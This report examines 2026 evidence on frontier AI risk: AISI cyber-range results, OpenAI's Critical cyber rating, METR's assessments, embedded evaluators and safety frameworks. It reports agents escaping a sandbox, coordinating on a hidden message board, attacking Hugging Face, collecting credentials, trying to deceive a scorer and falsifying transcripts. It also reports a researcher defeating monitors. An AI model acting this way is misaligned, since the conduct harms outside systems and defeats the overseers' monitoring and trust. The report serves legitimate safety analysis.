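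Even so, the trial does not show that Anthropic was wrong to restrict Opus 4. Anthropic acted because it could not rule out the danger, and the trial does not rule it out either, because its confidence interval reaches 2.62. A company that requires evidence of harm before it acts could cite the same trial as a reason to release a similar model with fewer safeguards.

### Models alone in a simulated network

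An AI agent can type commands itself, so testing its ability to attack computers does not require human participants. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether frontier models can break into them.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, and a security professional needs about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of AISI's ranges. Digital Today reports that on a separate set of very hard tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and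 Mythos Preview 68.6%. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in the earlier ranges, but it planted none in Zero Energy. The models started with network access but no login details, and their goal was to take administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median times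 and costs.

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time on this network. They are weaker evidence about other networks, because every run used the same design and the same faults. The models' methods give some reason to expect the ability to carry over. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest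 cyber test in five hours*).

Several conditions made the models' work easier. The range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' protective features for technical reasons, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A network configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services from the start. Other conditions may have limited them. Nobody guided them, and AISI thinks that bigger budgets or better supporting software could improve the results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI regards the result as a lower bound.

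AISI also disabled OpenAI's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so the result does not measure what a member of the public could do with the models. It is more relevant to someone who steals the model or defeats the safeguards, and to a misaligned model that attacks without being asked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company adds layers of monitoring because the model still answers about one in twelve of these requests.

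AISI did not measure uplift in the strict sense, because it did not compare human attackers with and without the models. But if a model can carry out an attack alone, the user's skill matters much less than it did in the biology trial. An untrained person with unrestricted access to GPT-6.2 Astra would need to supply little more than a target.

### The "Critical" rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks with no human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

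On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* stated that the company "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra is Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, it had concluded that the model was Critical, the first it had placed at that level.

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. GPT-6 Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In other tests with experts, it broke through the defences of a hardened web browser and operating system.

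An outside company, Irregular, tested the same model on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% of each. Irregular therefore agrees with OpenAI that the model is a large advance, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

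AISI says its December results support the Critical rating. They bear mainly on the second condition, because the models received only a general goal and found their own way through a hardened network. However, the configuration error meant that the models effectively began with a foothold inside the network, so the test does not fully show that they could manage an attack from start to finish. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the test. The first condition requires success against "many" real critical systems, and neither a test on a simulated company nor OpenAI's two published examples establishes that.

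OpenAI's rating is more persuasive than a warning in an executive's essay because it led the company to delay parts of the model's development and release and to limit who could use its most advanced cyber abilities. A developer has little commercial reason to slow its own launch, though it may enjoy the publicity of having built a dangerously capable model.

### Why the cyber evidence came faster

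The money and time needed to repeat an experiment explain much of the difference. At the median price, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000. The laboratory trial took about 22,600 hours of participants' time, and only nine people completed the central tasks. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released it. A biology trial that began on 10 November would have finished its laboratory work in January.

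Scoring is also quicker and leaves less to argue about, because a computer can check whether the model gained control of the network. The tester can put a different model through the same range under the same conditions. In the biology trial, participants varied in skill, patience and willingness to use the models, which hid whatever effect the models had. Researchers cannot run a realistic end-to-end biological test, because that would mean making a weapon.

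Someone has to read the records of a run before trusting a quick score, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Failures are also harder to interpret than successes. While one success proves that a model can do a task under the test's conditions, even repeated failures don't prove that it can't. AISI has found that how capable an agent appears changes when it is allowed to use more computing, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different instructions.

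AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy by early December, and it expects to test other companies' models later. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI cannot use this range to settle whose model is more dangerous, though they can agree that models have become much better at attacking networks.

### Attacks in the real world

A model that can break into a simulated network does not necessarily cause more break-ins. Through most of 2026, British officials saw a large rise in the number of flaws that companies repaired but no matching rise in attacks, Martin reported in September (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). In early November, the head of the NCSC said the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month, but experts had still not observed a corresponding rise in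 exploitation (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

Three weeks later the agency's account had changed. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, in several sectors. The article added that the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker, but that AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This statement and the earlier ones may both be right, since attackers can use AI more often without exploiting the new flaws it has uncovered.

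This evidence bears on the disagreement between Zuckerberg, who expects wide access to AI to make computer systems safer, and Pachocki, who thinks there is only a short time to protect them. The pace of repairs fits Zuckerberg's view. But a repair protects only the organisations that install it, and attackers can still target those that haven't. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers would benefit more because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely.

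Counting attacks will not quickly settle which of them is right. Many victims never report an attack, investigators often cannot tell whether AI was involved, and a rise in incidents might reflect better detection. It would help to run controlled tests in which one AI attacks a network while people or another AI defend it. The case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the British government has begun trying frontier models in its cyber defence. A shared measure of how long organisations take to fix a flaw after someone finds it would also give direct evidence about Pachocki's window.

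### Whether to hold a model back

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public and instead gave access to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software first. Anthropic's testers had found that the model, when told to, could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems.

OpenAI responded with a restricted model of its own, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in a limited release to vetted experts. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* presents the release as part of the growing competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI may have shared Anthropic's assessment of the danger, or it may have wanted a product for the same customers. OpenAI later delayed GPT-6 Astra and then limited access to its advanced cyber abilities, which is better evidence that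 the two companies had come to treat the danger similarly.

The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on what else attackers can get. By the end of April, GPT-5.5 was performing about as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's hardest tasks, so one company's restraint could not have kept the ability from others for long unless OpenAI had shown similar restraint. Models that anyone can download also limit what restraint can achieve. AISI found in July that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the shorter gap held, downloadable models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in the first months of 2027.

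Downloadable models may take longer than the measured gap to match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI cautions that the gap does not predict whether they will. A joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty cheaply by running each new downloadable model on the same cyber ranges.

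A developer that withholds a model therefore gains a delay of some months at most, unless its rivals also hold back. Those months are a good reason to withhold it if one thinks defenders will use them to repair critical systems, but someone who thinks most organisations will repair nothing until attackers force them to will see less benefit, and may prefer to give every defender the model at once. Each side can cite the NCSC's November findings, which described attackers using both cheap downloadable models, which restrictions on a frontier model do not affect, and illegal resellers of access to commercial models, which better controls might stop.

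Restrictions also hinder the people they are meant to protect. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. A hospital's security team that cannot get approval in time may have weaker tools than a criminal who has bought access illegally. Developers could measure how often this happens, but they would still have to decide how many defenders they are willing to block to stop one attacker.

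## Signs of misalignment seen by outside investigators

A cyber range tests what a model can do when told to attack, but the best evidence about misalignment is usually inside the company that built the model, in training records, unreleased models and logs of past incidents. Between summer 2025 and autumn 2026, frontier developers gradually let outsiders see more of this evidence.

### Two rivals test each other's models

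In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some safeguards around their own models that could have interfered with the tests.

In OpenAI's tests, when a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, the Claude models followed the developer slightly more reliably than o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and clearly more reliably than the others. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On questions designed to test whether models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. In tests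 for scheming, where a model deceives people or secretly works against them, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic looked for flattery of users, self-preservation, whistleblowing, help with misuse and abilities that could undermine safety testing. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any model. Of OpenAI's models, o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse.

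The technology news site VentureBeat reported that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Claude. OpenAI accepted that its models could improve in several areas Anthropic had identified, including flattery and cooperation with misuse, but said it was already working on most of them and that GPT-5, released in the meantime, did better. A company gains little by praising a competitor's product, so these admissions are more convincing than what either company says about its own models.

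The comparison was inexact. To test how models handle conflicting instructions, OpenAI used prompts that its testers had developed by attacking particular models, then replayed them to the others. It expected Claude to do well on prompts aimed at OpenAI's models, and Claude may have weaknesses that those prompts missed. In one jailbreak test, Claude seemed worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. OpenAI also warned that the tests were deliberately difficult and did not measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

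The exercise gave neither company much reason to change its mind about the larger risk. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings about its reasoning models matched what it had already seen internally, and expected results do little to change an estimate. Both companies tested models that were already on sale, but they worry most about models still in development. Some of the results could also be judged differently by people with different values. The companies could agree that Claude refused 70% of the questions and still disagree about whether a cautious model that is often unhelpful is better than a helpful one that sometimes invents facts.

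### Four companies and one assessor

The next exercise covered models that the public had never seen. METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, assessed AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It published the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved what confidential information METR could publish. METR also wrote a public report on the whole industry, and the companies had no right to block it.

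METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made these deployments hard to shut down.

The evidence for this conclusion came mostly from real behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers knowingly acted against their users' intentions. The incidents came from published reports, the companies' private disclosures and METR's own tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, which sceptics often dismiss as contrived. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to seem to have finished. But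 outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent to test whether the company's monitoring would catch it. The researcher defeated the monitors with modest effort. However, a model has to plan in written reasoning that monitors can read. If the monitors had had access to the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

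METR disclosed how its dependence on the companies affected the report. Any company could have dropped out silently before approving the release of its information, so readers don't know whether any took part besides the four that stayed. Companies could remove or anonymise their own confidential information, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing material was very important to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report therefore gives the four rivals a common finding about the state of the industry, but not a way to settle whose models misbehave more.

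### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger incident followed two months later. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some left their test environment and attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's.

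METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research network, although OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that they did not affect its customers' data.

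Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July, and by 20 July staff had traced the attack to the company's agents. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

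Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that this first announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a full technical report but had given no date.

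Hugging Face published its analysis of the attack on 29 July. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a 91-page one. The outside investigators found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the test answers, and that most of them were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Early accounts had wrongly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had found each answer by the intended method. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

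OpenAI's report supports the same explanation, but the two reports are not fully independent because OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation when writing its own. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the outside investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. They had agreed to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in all.

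OpenAI set the period the outside investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the first improvised message boards, which agents had created during training in May, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked for about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned remedies.

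In late July, METR had described what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need. The table compares this with what the investigators got.

| What METR said a thorough inquiry needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had locked away the model behind most of the attack |
| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
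| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; how training produced the behaviour was outside the scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them, using about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Agents in the incident had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments.

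METR took no payment beyond the free access. OpenAI could remove any confidential information from the public report, except for a general description of the terms. OpenAI also limited the public report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stood by their conclusions but admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some decisions about wording and redactions.

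Some readers thought OpenAI had taken credit for an independent inquiry while keeping too much control over it. They wanted something closer to an American air-crash investigation, in which investigators have full access and are free to publish what they find. Forlini noted that OpenAI's own report left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. METR's report describes them in general terms. OpenAI told each agent to use one particular flaw and warned that other methods would fail, so the agents were not simply following a careless prompt.

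The inquiry gives good evidence about what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it, but much less about how they came to behave that way or what they would do if they were more capable. People who interpret the incident differently disagree mainly about those last two questions.

### How much the incident says about future models

In September, Amodei warned that a more capable swarm might take over the internet within six to twelve months. He meant a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His warning became a central argument in the dispute over slowing AI development.

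The warning is based on two predictions, that agents' abilities will keep growing quickly and that their misalignment will not decrease much. There is good evidence for the first, including AISI's results on Zero Energy. The second is more doubtful because OpenAI is now training its models specifically against the behaviour seen in July, though nobody yet knows how well this works.

A botnet would also have to survive people's attempts to remove it. The July agents never showed that they could do this, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply when many of their runs ended on 12 July. Amodei's case would be stronger if tests showed that agents could keep operating on other people's machines against active defenders, or if METR, which tentatively planned a second risk assessment for late 2026, found that rogue deployments had become hard to shut down. It would be weaker if researchers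 showed that each new model breaks its limits less often on equally difficult tasks. If no such attack happened by September 2027, that alone would prove little, because companies might have prevented it by taking the warning seriously.

OpenAI reports that some of the agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. They did not need a desire for power to become dangerous. Their behavior resembles instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek similar resources, which the worried forecasters of 2023 had expected on theoretical grounds. It is still weak evidence for the full theory, since these agents all had much the same goal, passing a test.

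The incident could instead be mainly one company's security failure. Amodei rejects this reading, but there is evidence for it. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this activity was, so OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing. Its monitoring then missed the attack on Hugging Face for about a week. A company with better monitoring might have stopped the agents on the first day.

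Poor security explains how far the agents got but not why they tried. METR's 44 earlier incidents involved agents from several companies, and Amodei acknowledges, against his own company's interest, similar but less severe ones at Anthropic. Even so, a list of incidents cannot show whether OpenAI's models are unusually prone to this behaviour. If one company had 20 incidents in 100 million agent runs and another had 5 in 1 million, the second would have fewer incidents but 25 times the rate. Companies that monitor their agents more closely will also find more incidents.

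The best comparison would give several companies' models the same difficult tasks, secure environment and computing budget. The "one company" reading would gain support if only OpenAI's models regularly tried to escape, although the fault would then lie in OpenAI's training as well as its security. It would be hard to defend if every company's models did so.

The test conditions may also have been too unusual for the results to show much about ordinary use. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test and let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents in the test never used the board. But of the 533 that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack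 began, more than 90% soon joined it.

Two findings suggest that the test alone does not explain the incident. OpenAI's agents had been sending each other unauthorised messages in training since May, and the rate of serious cases rose during a training run that contributed to the main model. METR had also found agents from other developers cheating on hard tasks months earlier. Impossible tasks also arise outside laboratories, since a customer may ask an agent to repair a program without knowing that the repair cannot work.

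Researchers could test this reading by giving some agents solvable tasks and others impossible ones, and letting half of each group report that a task cannot be done. If agents stopped misbehaving whenever they had an acceptable way to give up, test conditions would explain much of what happened and developers would have a simple remedy. If agents still broke out when the task was solvable, or did so during ordinary work for customers, the explanation would fail. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this experiment on the model that led the attack, and OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, would be the closest substitute.

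These explanations can all be partly right. Impossible tasks may have prompted the agents to cheat, training may have taught them to persist, and weak monitoring may have let them continue for days. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and names faults in its training and safeguards as well as in its tests. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore disagree very little about the July record itself. It remains uncertain how strongly that record suggests that catastrophic swarms are close, which is a question about likelihood ratios.

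Outsiders' reactions also need some discounting, because most commentators on this subject have some connection to at least one of the companies. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued soon after the attack that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the attack's implications. The column discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic, though that does not make the argument wrong.

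### Evaluators inside the companies

After the incident, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such arrangements. Outsiders have usually tested only finished models, shortly before release. The July attack came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so those tests could not have caught it. Evaluators who see only the finished model also cannot judge how well the company monitors its agents or responds to warnings.

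Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun this work. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company computers and desks and can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The company cannot veto METR's findings, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

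METR had accepted much weaker terms shortly before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, but readers knew this only because METR disclosed it, and they could not have known about a review that Anthropic had vetoed.

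OpenAI followed in November with pilot agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or human control over them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce has a six-week pilot to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

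The companies' powers have varied considerably from one arrangement to the next.

| Arrangement in 2026 | What outsiders can see | What the company can do to their findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's industry report, February to May | Internal models and selected confidential information | Redact or anonymise its own information, or leave silently; no veto over the public report |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Records of one incident | Redact any confidential information |
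| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Require limited redactions; no veto |
| Four organisations at OpenAI, from November | Different material for each, within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

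Critics said OpenAI's programme fell short of the promise Altman made in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. This rule could discourage an employee who has noticed a problem that managers missed, as an OpenAI team did in May. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but agreed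 that the terms did not meet Altman's promise.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has, and that it is too closely tied to the company to be independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Under Anthropic's own narrower criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

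METR has nevertheless published conclusions that Anthropic might not have chosen. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact confidential information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the redacted information. Such disclosures help readers judge how much to trust a conclusion, but rival companies still cannot check it, just as they cannot check METR's redacted report on the speed of Anthropic's research.

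Because METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, it could use the same definitions and tests at each and compare how often the two companies' agents break the limits set for them. That would help show whether the July incident reflected one company's failings or a problem all developers share. METR avoided such comparisons in its industry report, and either company could probably redact the figures METR would need to publish one.

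## How much proof each company's safety framework asks for

A company's duties after a worrying result depend on its safety framework, and the frameworks differ in how strong the evidence must be, who must supply it and what the company compares its model with. If METR compared the companies and found that one developer's agents break their limits twice as often as another's, that finding alone would not oblige either company to do anything.

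### Five frameworks side by side

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed it in early December. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) because models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI still used the framework to rate GPT-6 Astra in September, and in November it described its safeguards for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

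The table gives the Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI policies as they stood in 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passages about rivals from the Google DeepMind and Meta policies.

| Framework | What triggers safeguards | Who must show what | Absolute or marginal risk | If a rival is laxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A capability, such as significant help for people with basic training who want to make biological weapons | The developer should make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely | Absolute; a marginal argument requires extra disclosure | Of its industry-wide standards: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
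| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" capability | Staff must satisfy leaders that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Partly marginal, compared with the tools of 2021 | May lower safeguards, on conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A "critical capability level" | Staff must make a safety case to an internal review body | Mostly absolute | Security levels "may be adjusted" |
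| Meta, February 2025 | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Staff must find that the model would do so | Marginal | A rival's similar model can keep Meta's below the threshold |
| xAI, August 2025 | A set score on chosen tests | xAI must show that its model answers fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests about weapons | A fixed score, whatever rivals' models do | Williams and colleagues list no such clause |

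Anthropic has changed its standard of proof several times. Its first policy, in 2023, relied on tests chosen in advance. From October 2024, it required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or raise false alarms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk "below acceptable levels". The February 2026 rewrite split that promise into a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which contains the "strong argument" standard. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet this standard for known types of biological weapon and for sabotage by its own models.

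Critics differ on the harm this change does. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research group, warns that rivals may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a different complaint about OpenAI's standard. It objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI has since moved towards asking for more. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.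 Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration.

The two companies' thresholds for recursive self-improvement are easier to compare because both contain numbers. Anthropic's applies if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, automated research is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold requires either a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, or an AI research scientist with superhuman ability. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A company with that speedup would be at or near Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's fivefold one. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* adds that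 OpenAI certifies its own compliance and never defines a "generational" improvement.

Anthropic's number is also hard to apply. The company revised the threshold in April and July 2026 and says that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, the threshold would not apply if AI only kept progress from slowing. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

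### An illustration: one result, three duties

In this invented example, a company asks 150 biology students to plan a difficult experiment that could help someone make a weapon. Fifty have only the internet, 50 also have a rival's model that anybody can download, and 50 also have the company's new model. The numbers who succeed are 6, 8 and 9, respectively, and everybody accepts these data. The success rate with the new model is 1.5 times the rate with the internet alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 3.9, so the model might lower the success rate or nearly quadruple it.

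Under Anthropic's policy, the company could not argue that the model gives too little help to matter, because the trial doesn't rule out a large effect. It would have to argue that its safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic says it will keep protections at least as strong as those it adopted for Claude Opus 4. The company would still have to describe the absolute risk in its regular risk reports, even though its rival got a similar result.

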